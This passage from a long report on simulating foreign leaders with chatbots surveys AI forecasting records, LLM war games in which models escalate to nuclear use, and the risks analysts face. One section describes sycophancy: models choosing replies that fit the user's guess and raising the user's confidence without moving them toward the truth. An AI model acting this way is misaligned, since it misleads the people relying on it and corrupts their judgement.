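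The closest evidence is indirect and gives role-play little support. Helm and Dassori got much better predictions by measuring the tone of simulated members' answers than by asking the members to vote. Su and colleagues found that GPT-5 predicted people's choices about as well when asked how an ordinary person would answer as when asked to play the individual. Neither study compared role-play with asking a model directly for a probability. In Kreutner and colleagues' simulation of the European Parliament, role-playing models used real details from a politician's life to argue plausibly for a position the politician had not taken.

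Direct forecasting has a much better record and has improved quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26, a statistical tie, in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

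Bots have also caught up with people in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both. A bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the summer of 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026, and AFP reported that they finished first and second in September. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

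A separate benchmark suggests the same. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *The copier line*, a sceptical analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the market prices they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat those prices. On those questions a forecaster could score very well by copying the price. Analysts often have no such price for a foreign leader's private decision, so AI forecasters may predict these decisions less well than their benchmark scores suggest.

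A leader chatbot should have to predict leaders' decisions better than a good AI forecaster that has the same documents. An agency could put each question to both, record the answers, and compare their Brier scores once the real leaders had acted. Any one leader makes few important decisions, so the agency would need to combine results from many leaders, and probably wait several years, to detect a modest difference.

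## How simulated governments and leaders behave in crisis games

Governments most need to predict foreign leaders during a crisis, when a wrong guess could start a war. They have few past crises to learn from, and nuclear powers have never used nuclear weapons on each other. Researchers therefore study crisis games, in which people or models play governments in a simulated confrontation. In some of these games, language models use nuclear weapons far more readily than any real leader has since 1945, while in others they are calmer than the governments they represent. The rules of the game, the model's training and the description of the leader could each produce either result, and few studies can separate their effects.

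### How Snow Globe runs a game

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes three kinds of participant in Snow Globe, In-Q-Tel's public war-game software. Players represent individuals, such as presidents or advisers. Teams combine their members' answers into one. A moderator, called the control, presents the situation, asks for moves and works out what happens next. People or language models can fill any of these roles, so an officer could play against a simulated president, or a person could moderate a game between two models.

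Players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. Each receives the history of the game, a persona and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The control then merges everyone's plans into one account of the following month or year. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" to the control's prompt was enough to produce events that no leader had ordered.

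The software produces a written history of the game, and users can ask questions about it in a chat window, such as whether anyone consulted a lawyer. The same game can end differently each time, and the software is fast enough to play it many times. It finished one exercise in less than a minute, while a small group of people takes twenty minutes or more.

Hogan and Brennen tested whether personas affect the outcome, using two invented countries that both wanted the same province. They ran each combination of leaders 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in one run when both leaders were doves, in four when one was a hawk, and in 14 when both were hawks. The difference between one and 14 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between one and four could be. However, the hawks had instructions to pursue their goals "even if it requires starting a war", so the test shows that a model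 can follow an instruction about war, which is easier than working out from a biography what a leader would do. A language model also refereed the games, so any bias it had towards war or peace could have affected the outcomes as well as the plans.

### Models that escalate

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act for eight simulated countries during a 14-day crisis. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war. All five escalated early and none de-escalated over the course of a game, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally ordered violent or nuclear attacks.

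Newer models are still not reliably cautious. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models, some of which reason through a problem before answering. Better reasoning did not stop the models from making catastrophic choices.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear superpower. On every turn, the two leaders assessed the situation, predicted each other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. Any nuclear-level choice carried a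 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made it more severe.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, for example in a limited strike on a military target. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took, returning their forces to where they had been before the crisis, made up about 7 percent of moves. Real leaders do make concessions. Payne loosely based the two superpowers on the United States and the Soviet Union around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, which Khrushchev ended by withdrawing his missiles.

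The rules explain some of this. After each turn, the side that had taken the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding nearly always meant losing territory. In some scenarios, Payne also warned leaders that backing down would destroy their credibility, and in one he told them that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne had no human players, so the study can't show how often people would have conceded under the same rules.

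GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, its most severe action in a typical game was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities, and it won six of eight games. It twice ended up in all-out nuclear war, but both times an accident had escalated a less extreme choice. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

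*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in a simpler game. Across four models, 65 percent of ordinary games ended in war. The share rose to 81.3 percent with more players and fell to 42.5 percent when players could communicate. When players knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. Nobody can punish an attack made in the last round, so knowing when the game ends gives each side a reason to strike first. GPT-5 went to war most often, in 96.3 percent of its games. Its successor, GPT-5.2, was the most restrained of Payne's three models when there was no deadline, so a model's behaviour in one game does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

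Newer models also respond strongly to how a researcher presents a dispute. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a conflict between allies over Greenland. All eight escalated more often when the prompt primed them with coercion. Mistral Large 3, for example, escalated in 21 percent of rounds, up from 5 percent. The study counted harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, so its results are much less alarming than a similar rise in nuclear strikes would be.

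### Models that are too reasonable

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0, already outdated by then, played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. On each turn, the NATO players had half an hour to agree on a response, and the model produced a single coordinated Russian decision.

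When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the simulated Russia sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. The attachés recognised this mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and limited force as typical of Russia. It also left them divided over whether to press on or show restraint.

But the attachés and four outside Russia specialists also found the adversary too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, never directly pressured another head of state and never reacted out of proportion. It escalated step by step, whereas the specialists said Russia has historically swung between restraint and drastic action. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland favourable terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export there.

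Wolfe partly blames the prompt, which penalised escalation according to the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Wolfe also blames the model's training, because models trained on a broad range of text tend to give reasoned, consensus-style answers. The prompt gave Putin's regime more weight than any other institution, but it didn't describe his temperament or appetite for risk, as a leader profile would. We therefore can't tell from this game whether a model with a good profile of Putin would still have been too calm. It was also a single game with one model, and no human team played Russia for comparison.

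*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students at US universities who had played four simulations, covering the Arctic, the Middle East, tensions over Taiwan and a wildfire in the United States. The models received the same briefings as the students and chose from the same menus of three to six actions. In the first round, the models picked the students' action 25 percent (Grok) to 54 percent (Gemini) of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Picking at random from menus of that size would give between 17 and 33 percent, so the second-round choices were probably little better than chance.

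The study's design may account for some of the drop. The wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement, lasted only one round, so it raised only the first-round figures. The students also heard the results of the first round before choosing again, while the models had to answer for both rounds in a single reply. The human participants were students rather than heads of government, and each model had instructions to act as an analyst deciding for every country, not to play a particular leader.

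Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models still explained their choices in cooperative language. About a third of each model's explanations focused mainly on stability and de-escalation, and few justified an action as a way to weaken or dominate a rival. If a leader chatbot does the same, a simulated hardliner could choose the same action as the real one but give reasons the real one never would.

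### Whether the leader or the model explains a reply

Suppose a simulated president threatens to blow up a dam. The model may make the threat because the leader's profile describes someone who hates to look weak. Or it may tend to make threats in that kind of crisis whichever leader it is playing, in which case the threat is not evidence about the president.

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) varied both the country and the model. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. They produced 66,473 questions by inserting different countries into 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then put the questions to seven models, all now superseded.

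When the only choices were to use force or not, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so that often for China, India or Russia. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B were significantly more escalatory than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the three, but it mostly chose to threaten force once the researchers added that option.

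Jensen and colleagues asked what a country *should* do, so the answers are advice, not predictions. The study also had no human answers for comparison. If the same bias affects role-play, simulated Russian and Chinese leaders would be milder than simulated American ones in an identical crisis.

Payne's games come closer to testing a leader chatbot because the models received leader profiles. President Alpha is cautious, intellectual and concerned about his image. Premier Beta is unpredictable, cunning and fond of dramatic gestures. All three models played both leaders, and Payne reports that each kept its own style in either role. In a scenario about keeping allies loyal, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini were threatening cities within 16 turns. The leaders and their armies were the same, so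 the difference came from the models or, since these are single games, from chance.

The profiles may still have had an effect. President Alpha always had more nuclear weapons and was always the aggressor, while Premier Beta always had the larger army, so any effect of their personalities can't be separated from the effect of their positions.

A model's own tendencies probably come in part from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Payne suggests that raters reward diplomatic language, so GPT-5.2 learned to avoid escalation even when that made it lose the game. A 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues fits this explanation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4-Base, the only model in that study without RLHF, escalated the most.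 But models without RLHF are also worse at following instructions, so confusion may explain some of GPT-4-Base's attacks. Payne acknowledges that outsiders cannot prove the link without access to OpenAI's training. If the explanation is right, a chatbot built on a model like GPT-5.2 could make an aggressive leader seem mild in ordinary conversations and then far more extreme once an analyst mentions an ultimatum.

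Profiles clearly change how a model describes itself. *Stable Personas* (2026) gave models personas with mild, moderate or strong ADHD traits. The persona explained about 90 percent of the variation in trait scores, and the choice of model less than 3 percent. Profiles seem to have less influence on what a model does. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of AI agents making clinical decisions, cites research in which the story around a task explained several times more of the models' behaviour than their personas did. The persona effects that carried over from one story to another came from descriptions whose wording matched actions. This fits Snow Globe's hawks, whose instructions mentioned starting a war, and is another reason for profiles to record what leaders have done.

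None of the four main studies combined a leader profile with a human comparison.

| Study | Role given to the models | Models | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Two invented leaders with profiles | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | None |
| Wolfe | The Russian state, with no profile of Putin | ChatGPT 4.0 | Attachés and Russia specialists judged how realistic it was |
| Solopova and colleagues | An analyst deciding for every country | Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3, Qwen 3.5-Plus | Student groups chose from the same actions |
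| Jensen and colleagues | An adviser to one country | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B | None |

### An experiment that would separate them

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, used a method that an agency could adapt. They built a simulated social network, gave the same personas to different models in turn, and counted the comments on each persona's posts. With four models in the network, the choice of model accounted for 32 percent of the variation in comments and the persona for 6 percent. Those figures are weak evidence about how models handle ultimatums, but rotating models through the same personas would also work in a crisis game.

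Imagine that the larger neighbour of Orvia, the invented country, has closed a dam on their shared river and massed troops on the border. The researchers keep the scenario, the armies and the available options fixed, and change only the president. In some runs it is Ana Verin, the former engineer. In others it is Karl Osk, a retired general who has started two border clashes, or simply "the president of Orvia" with no description. The researchers then repeat everything with a second model. They run each combination 100 times and count how often the president orders an attack. The results might look like this:

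| President | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 20% | 60% |
| Verin | 10% | 50% |
| Osk | 40% | 80% |

Changing the leader from Verin to Osk raises the attack rate by 30 points with either model, while changing the model from A to B raises it by 40 points whoever is president. An analyst who had only Model B would see Verin attack in half of the runs and might conclude that she is dangerous. But Model B attacks even more often when it is given no description of the president, which suggests the opposite.

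For the two named presidents, the calculation is

attack rate = average + leader effect + model effect + interaction

Their four results average 45 percent. The leader effect is −15 points for Verin and +15 for Osk, and the model effect is −20 for Model A and +20 for Model B. These effects fully account for Osk's result on Model B (45 + 15 + 20 = 80 percent), so the interaction is zero.

Real results would rarely be this consistent. If Osk, like Verin, had attacked in only 50 percent of Model B's runs, replacing one leader with the other would change the attack rate only on Model A. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found this kind of interaction when models simulated computer users. A persona tailored to the scenario raised GPT-4.1's average score by 7.4 points but lowered GPT-4.1-Mini's by 6.6. The researchers therefore need to test every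 leader with every model.

They also need more than 100 runs per combination. The 10-point gap between Verin and the undescribed president on Model B has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could be due to chance.

Running the same prompt more times would not show how much the results depend on its wording. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites one study in which rewording a crisis prompt changed the models' decisions, and another in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. The researchers should repeat the whole comparison with several wordings and several crises, with and without a deadline. They should also script the neighbour's moves in advance. If the model being tested also played the neighbour or acted as referee, its tendencies would affect the neighbour's moves or the referee's rulings as well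 as its own decisions.

Simulations of real leaders need a further check, because a model's training data includes a great deal about someone like Vladimir Putin, and his name alone may produce a stereotype. Running the profile without the name, and the name without the profile, would show whether the agency's own assessment adds anything. A developer could also run the same model before and after RLHF to see how much of its behaviour comes from that training. Even if the profile changes the answers substantially, that would not show that it makes them more accurate.

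### What researchers have not tested

For *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), Pozniak and Sania screened almost 80,000 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that tested AI in foreign policy. Seven used strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization, and only five dealt with real-world statecraft. Those five include the 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues and another from that year, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. None of the five compared a simulated leader's decisions with the real leader's.

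The count is probably too low. The search covered work published up to 22 April 2026, but the five papers do not include Payne's games, the comparison with students or the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, which Pozniak and Sania cite elsewhere in their paper. Adding all three would bring the total to only eight.

Existing tests often reduce a negotiation to one or two measures, such as price, or to a multiple-choice question. Pozniak and Sania found that the tests rarely assess whether an agreement lasts, how the parties build trust or in what order they make concessions. Researchers have also given little attention to rare but catastrophic errors. These gaps matter for leader chatbots because analysts may most need to know how a leader bargains, as at Camp David.

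Researchers also lack a shared set of real cases, since governments keep most diplomatic records secret. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments or their suppliers may have run classified tests. The CIA would be better placed to run them than any university because it has records that outside researchers can't see.

Pozniak and Sania recommend testing models on narrow tasks instead of asking whether they are good at foreign policy. A test of whether a system can detect signs of escalation, for example, would specify the scenario, the real and misleading signals, and when the system should report uncertainty. They also recommend comparing people working alone, models working alone and people working with models. None of the crisis games described here made that three-way comparison, although analysts who question a leader chatbot are working with a model.

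## How an analyst can use or misread a simulated leader

A chatbot that predicts a leader's behavior badly can still help an analyst search the leader's record, rehearse a negotiation or look for holes in a draft assessment. These uses are much less demanding, and the analyst can catch many of the chatbot's mistakes without waiting for the real leader to act.

### What each use requires

Suppose an analyst asks the simulated Ana Verin, president of the invented country of Orvia, what she has said about the river treaty since taking office. The tool has to find the right passages and link to them so the analyst can open each one. It doesn't need to resemble Verin, and playing her may even get in the way, because a first-person answer mixes her real words with invented ones. US diplomats already search documents by asking a chatbot questions, without any role-play. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski,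 2026) describes State Department trainers who use Google's NotebookLM to let new officers ask questions about procedural guidance.

A diplomat who rehearses a meeting with Verin needs a realistic range of objections, including some the president may never raise. The rehearsal fails if the simulated president gives in too easily or always reacts the same way. The simulated Russia in Wolfe's Arctic game never reacted out of proportion, so it would have been poor preparation for a counterpart who does.

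An analyst whose draft concludes that Verin will refuse can also ask the simulated president to argue against it. Even if nine of her ten objections are worthless, one that is sound and new improves the draft after only a few minutes' work. A one-in-ten success rate would be disastrous in a tool for predicting decisions. In an interview published as SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, had this kind of use in mind when he compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend" whose odd remarks push people out of their usual thinking.

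The CIA and In-Q-Tel have a little evidence that AI can supply new ideas. In April 2025 they gave six people AI assistants for a war game on their Snow Globe software. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that three-quarters of those who answered a survey afterwards said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Probably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. They rated how new the suggestions were, not how good.

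Prediction requires much more, because the chatbot's answer has to match the leader's actual decision, and published tests of simulated people give little reason to expect that it will.

| Use | What the tool has to get right | When the analyst can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the record | The passages and their sources | At once, by opening the documents |
| Rehearsing a negotiation | A realistic range of objections | Partly beforehand, by asking people who have met the leader |
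| Challenging a draft | An occasional objection that is new and sound | Within hours or days, against the evidence |
| Predicting a decision | The decision itself | After the leader acts |

### Diplomats who want to rehearse

Andrew Moore, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the case for simulated leaders partly from experience. Moore (2023), in *How AI Could Revolutionize Diplomacy*, recalls serving on Secretary of State John Kerry's team for the Iran nuclear talks of 2014 and 2015. The US Energy Department had built a replica of an Iranian nuclear site to test every way in which Iran might enrich uranium, and Moore argued that AI could run such experiments faster and far more cheaply. By 2025 Moore foresaw bots that simulate Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping so that diplomats can test responses to a crisis, according to an NPR report, WBGO's *Is AI the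 future of America's foreign policy?*

The replica is a good argument for simulation in general but a weaker one for simulating leaders, because uranium enrichment follows known physical laws. Moore also remembers diplomats meeting in every format from large plenaries to private conversations, trying to discover the intentions behind each side's positions. A simulated Iranian negotiator built before those meetings would have lacked the information the diplomats were looking for.

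Pavel Slunkin, a former diplomat, wants the State Department to go further. In *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), he suggests that officials could eventually practise against a "virtual twin" of their counterpart, or have two AI agents negotiate with each other thousands of times to find the best moves. In his invented example of the output, mentioning a 1963 treaty and offering two concessions "increases the likelihood of a deal by 34 percent". If the likelihood started at 50 percent, a diplomat could not tell whether it would rise to 67 percent or 84 percent. More importantly, the thousands of runs would measure how the two agents behave, and nobody could check the figure against thousands of real negotiations.

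Tono Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat who covers AI, proposes a more modest use in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*. Agents would simulate delegations from their past positions and voting records. Before proposing a text, a diplomat could see which phrases trigger objections and which delegations might be open to persuasion. Pérez-Hernández writes that this "is not a prediction". The method suits multilateral talks, where delegations often repeat old positions and leave a long public record. It would work much less well for simulating a president in a new crisis.

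Working tools are mostly simpler than these proposals. Kruchoski reports that ten teams of US diplomats built training tools, including chatbots for practising negotiation, at a six-hour hackathon in autumn 2025. The Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training won first place, apparently at the same event, with Negot[AI]tor. This tool, which is still in testing, uses diplomats' oral histories and published State Department records to suggest strategies and help users anticipate responses.

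The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the think tank behind the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, has built a simulator for a peace agreement between Russia and Ukraine. A user assembles a draft from 20 possible provisions and sees how Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe would probably react. According to CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*, the reactions come from a survey of policy specialists and people close to the negotiations, who scored from 0 to 10 how well each provision satisfies each party and how willing that party is to bargain over it. If a party's satisfaction falls below a minimum, the simulator displays a warning that the party may walk away.

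In *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?*, Jensen and Atalan warned that the plan's terms on territory, Ukrainian military power and amnesty could make it fail. AI helped the team identify the provisions, but the warning relied on human judgments rather than a simulated Putin. Those judgments may be wrong, but a user at least knows that they are experts' opinions about Russia. If a chatbot gave the same opinions in Putin's voice, they would be easier to mistake for Russia's position.

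CSIS came closer to simulating an adversary in July 2026, when members of two US House committees played Washington against Red Kraken, an AI agent playing Beijing, in a crisis over Taiwan. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by placing three more tokens on it than its opponent. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. As the Americans changed their defences, it moved to the software and data that shipping companies depend on.

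CSIS's *Red Kraken* praises the agent for "mimicking Beijing" but reports no test of the resemblance, such as asking China specialists to compare its moves with a human team's. The exercise was still useful because it showed the legislators that they had left logistics software exposed, which any capable attacker could exploit whether or not Beijing would choose to.

### What the sceptics say

Stefan Heumann, who directs the Berlin think tank Agora Digital Transformation, told NPR that personal relationships between leaders can change the course of negotiations and that AI can't replicate them. He also argued that AI "won't magically solve our intelligence problems on closed societies like North Korea or Russia". This is a serious objection to Moore's proposal to simulate Putin and Xi. Secret reporting would give the CIA an advantage over a think tank, but the agency also knows least about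 the most secretive leaders.

Andrew Reddie, who runs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, sees that this imbalance could also help adversaries, who could train their own systems on the large amount of material that open societies publish. He expects AI to work when diplomacy follows a familiar pattern. But if a problem is a true "black swan", an event without useful precedent, "AI tools are not going to be useful to you", he says in an NPR report carried by WBGO. This warning applies most strongly to prediction. Diplomats can still rehearse for an unprecedented event by describing it to the model, but they would have no reason to trust the simulated leader's choice.

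Deception is another problem. At a February 2026 panel about a Harvard project on AI in negotiations, one of the project's researchers warned that the fluency of language models isn't necessarily verifiable in world politics, and listed deliberate misrepresentation by negotiators among the main technical challenges, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026). If a president has spent years bluffing, a model trained to continue the president's record will reproduce the bluffs. An analyst can get decent negotiating practice from such a model, but it is a poor guide to what the president will finally accept.

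Even the people who build these tools have had strange results. Benjamin Jensen, who directs the Futures Lab, told NPR about a model that associated "deterrence" with police work and "Arctic" with snow. When asked about deterrence in the Arctic, its answer included speculation about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. A plausible mistake about Russian naval doctrine is more dangerous than such an absurd answer because a busy analyst might not notice it.

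Mediators seem to want something between Moore's vision and Heumann's refusal. CSIS and the Doha Forum brought together more than 45 mediators and technology experts, who worried most about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds recommend starting with a narrow pilot tool that simulates scenarios and leaving political judgment to people.

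### Sycophancy

A chatbot can also mislead an analyst by agreeing too readily. Language models tend to give users the answers they seem to want. This is called sycophancy, and it comes partly from training on people's ratings of the models' answers. A simulated president might concede an argument that the real one would reject, or give motives that fit the analyst's theory.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, measured the harm with a puzzle. They told 557 people recruited online that a hidden rule had produced the numbers 2, 4, 6. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their best guess at the rule and how sure they were, then received another sequence in the next round. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Someone who guesses "numbers that rise by two" learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, whereas 2, 8, 14 shows that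 the guess is wrong.

When the sequences came from a random list, regardless of what participants had guessed, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 behaving as it normally does, 5.9 percent did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as it did with a deliberately sycophantic version. With a version told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, 11.8 percent found the rule, so flattery alone doesn't explain the failure, and the choice of examples seems to matter more.

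Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly rational user would have this problem. Such a user revises a belief in a hypothesis *h* after a reply *d* by the rule

new belief in *h* ∝ P(*d* | *h*) × old belief in *h*

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The rule works if the reply reflects the world. If the chatbot instead chooses the reply to fit the hypothesis the user has just mentioned, the user's own guess comes back as evidence for itself. Averaged over many users, beliefs get no closer to the truth, but each user grows surer of the guess he or she started with.

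In the same way, an analyst who suspects that Verin will sign might ask her what she would need in December, and she would list conditions. A colleague who expects a refusal might ask why she can't trust her neighbour, and she would list grievances. Both analysts would come away more confident, and they would disagree more. The participants in the experiment were paid $1.10 to spend about five minutes on a puzzle, so trained analysts may well do better, but nobody has published the same test on analysts.

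Buying a better model may not help. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) gave fourteen leading models data to analyse, then pushed them towards a particular conclusion. It found that the models that were most accurate without pressure were often the ones that shifted most under it. Users' opinions are also a poor guide. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to reuse the models that gave them, so an agency that chose its chatbot by analysts' satisfaction could end up with the most agreeable one.

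### Trust in fluent answers

People also accept machine advice without checking it, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they already viewed AI favourably. An analyst working to a deadline with a fluent simulated president could leave its mistakes uncorrected for similar reasons.

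The nearest professional comparison is *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), which studied financial analysts before and after the data company FactSet introduced an AI platform. It found that forecasts in AI-assisted reports became less accurate. When a statistical model made forecasts from the information in the reports, their accuracy did not decline significantly. The researchers conclude that the information was sound but the analysts processed it badly, perhaps because the platform gave them more than they could absorb. They acknowledge that the statistical model may have benefited from hindsight. Still, financial analysts resemble intelligence analysts more closely than online volunteers do, and their forecasts are easier to score.

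Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public in an experiment on AI advice about national security. The military group was less prone to the bias and judged AI more realistically. The study attributes much of this to training, though people who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways.

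More explanation from an AI does not reliably improve people's decisions. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people received an AI's recommendation together with a language model's analysis of each factor behind it. The analyses did not significantly improve their decisions, though people relied on the AI more appropriately when the system selected which analysis to show them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, which may partly explain the result. Analysts can easily check a quotation, but they have no easy way to check a simulated president's account of what she will do in December.

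*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence for an easy remedy, which is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. An analyst could write down a forecast and the reasons for it before opening the chatbot. The Snow Globe game suggests that few people will check sources unprompted. Everyone who answered the survey agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", but according to the chat logs, only one of the six players, the one with the most experience of writing prompts, asked it for its sources and reasoning.

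### Treating the chatbot as a person

Intelligence officers have long been tempted to see personalities in machines. In 1960 Joseph Becker wrote in the CIA's journal that experienced operators sometimes insisted their computer had "a personality of its own". Kenneth Malphurs, a CIA analyst, revisited Becker's article in the journal's June 2026 issue, which the CIA released in part. He warns that orderly paragraphs and a confident tone are easy to mistake for judgment.

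Developers give a leader chatbot a personality on purpose, so the temptation to treat it as a person must be stronger. If the simulated Verin says she is tired of threats, an analyst may start to think of the real president as tired. After several hours of conversation, he may feel that he knows her, although he has never met her and the model has no access to her moods. Even careful writers can describe AI inconsistently. In the same issue, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University states that AI cannot think, but also calls it a "non-human mind".

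No published experiment has measured this effect among analysts who use leader chatbots. An agency could weaken it by introducing each answer with "A model given these five documents generated the following reply" instead of showing a portrait with a speech bubble. Analysts would then be less likely to mistake the model for the president.

### When the agency's own profile comes back as evidence

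The most serious error for an intelligence agency may be circular confirmation, in which the chatbot repeats the agency's own view and an analyst takes it as new support. Suppose the analyst thinks Verin is as likely to sign this year as not. The analyst then receives a secret report that Verin has promised her finance minister she will sign in December. The analyst judges such a report three times as likely if Verin means to sign as if she doesn't. This raises the odds that she will sign from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75 percent.

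The developers add the report to the chatbot's documents, and the simulated Verin now answers that she will sign after the election. If the analyst counts this answer as a second, independent sign of the same strength, the odds become 9:1, or 90 percent. A colleague then updates Verin's leader profile to say that she will probably sign, the chatbot retrieves the new profile, and its next reply is firmer. If the analyst also counts that reply, the odds become 27:1, or 96 percent, even though the agency still has only one report.

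The reply adds no evidence to the documents, because the model would have given the same answer to the same documents whether or not the real Verin intended to sign. It can still help an analyst who has not read the report or has missed a connection between two documents, but the evidence is in the documents, and the analyst should read them. An agency could also keep assessments that relied on the chatbot out of its document store, or at least label them.

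### Why a simulated reply can't be cited as evidence

US intelligence agencies already have rules that cover most of these mistakes. Congress demanded better analytic standards in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, according to the National Intelligence University. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The 2015 version, *Analytic Standards*, doesn't mention AI, but a later ODNI directive, *Artificial Intelligence*, refers questions of analytic bias back to it. Directive 203 applies to the assessments analysts produce, so it limits which chatbot answers they can put in a report but not what they can ask the chatbot.

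The simulated Verin might reply, "Not with an election six weeks away. In December I can sign, provided nobody can say I was forced." At least four of the directive's standards are relevant to this reply.

**Source quality.** An assessment has to describe its sources, including their access, motives and possible bias. The reply has none of these properties, because it blends a secret report, old speeches, a persona prompt and the model's training data. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, tells analysts to cite the most original usable source, which here is the secret report. On reading it, the analyst might find what the reply did not show, that the report came from an aide to the finance minister who wants the treaty and was not in the room.

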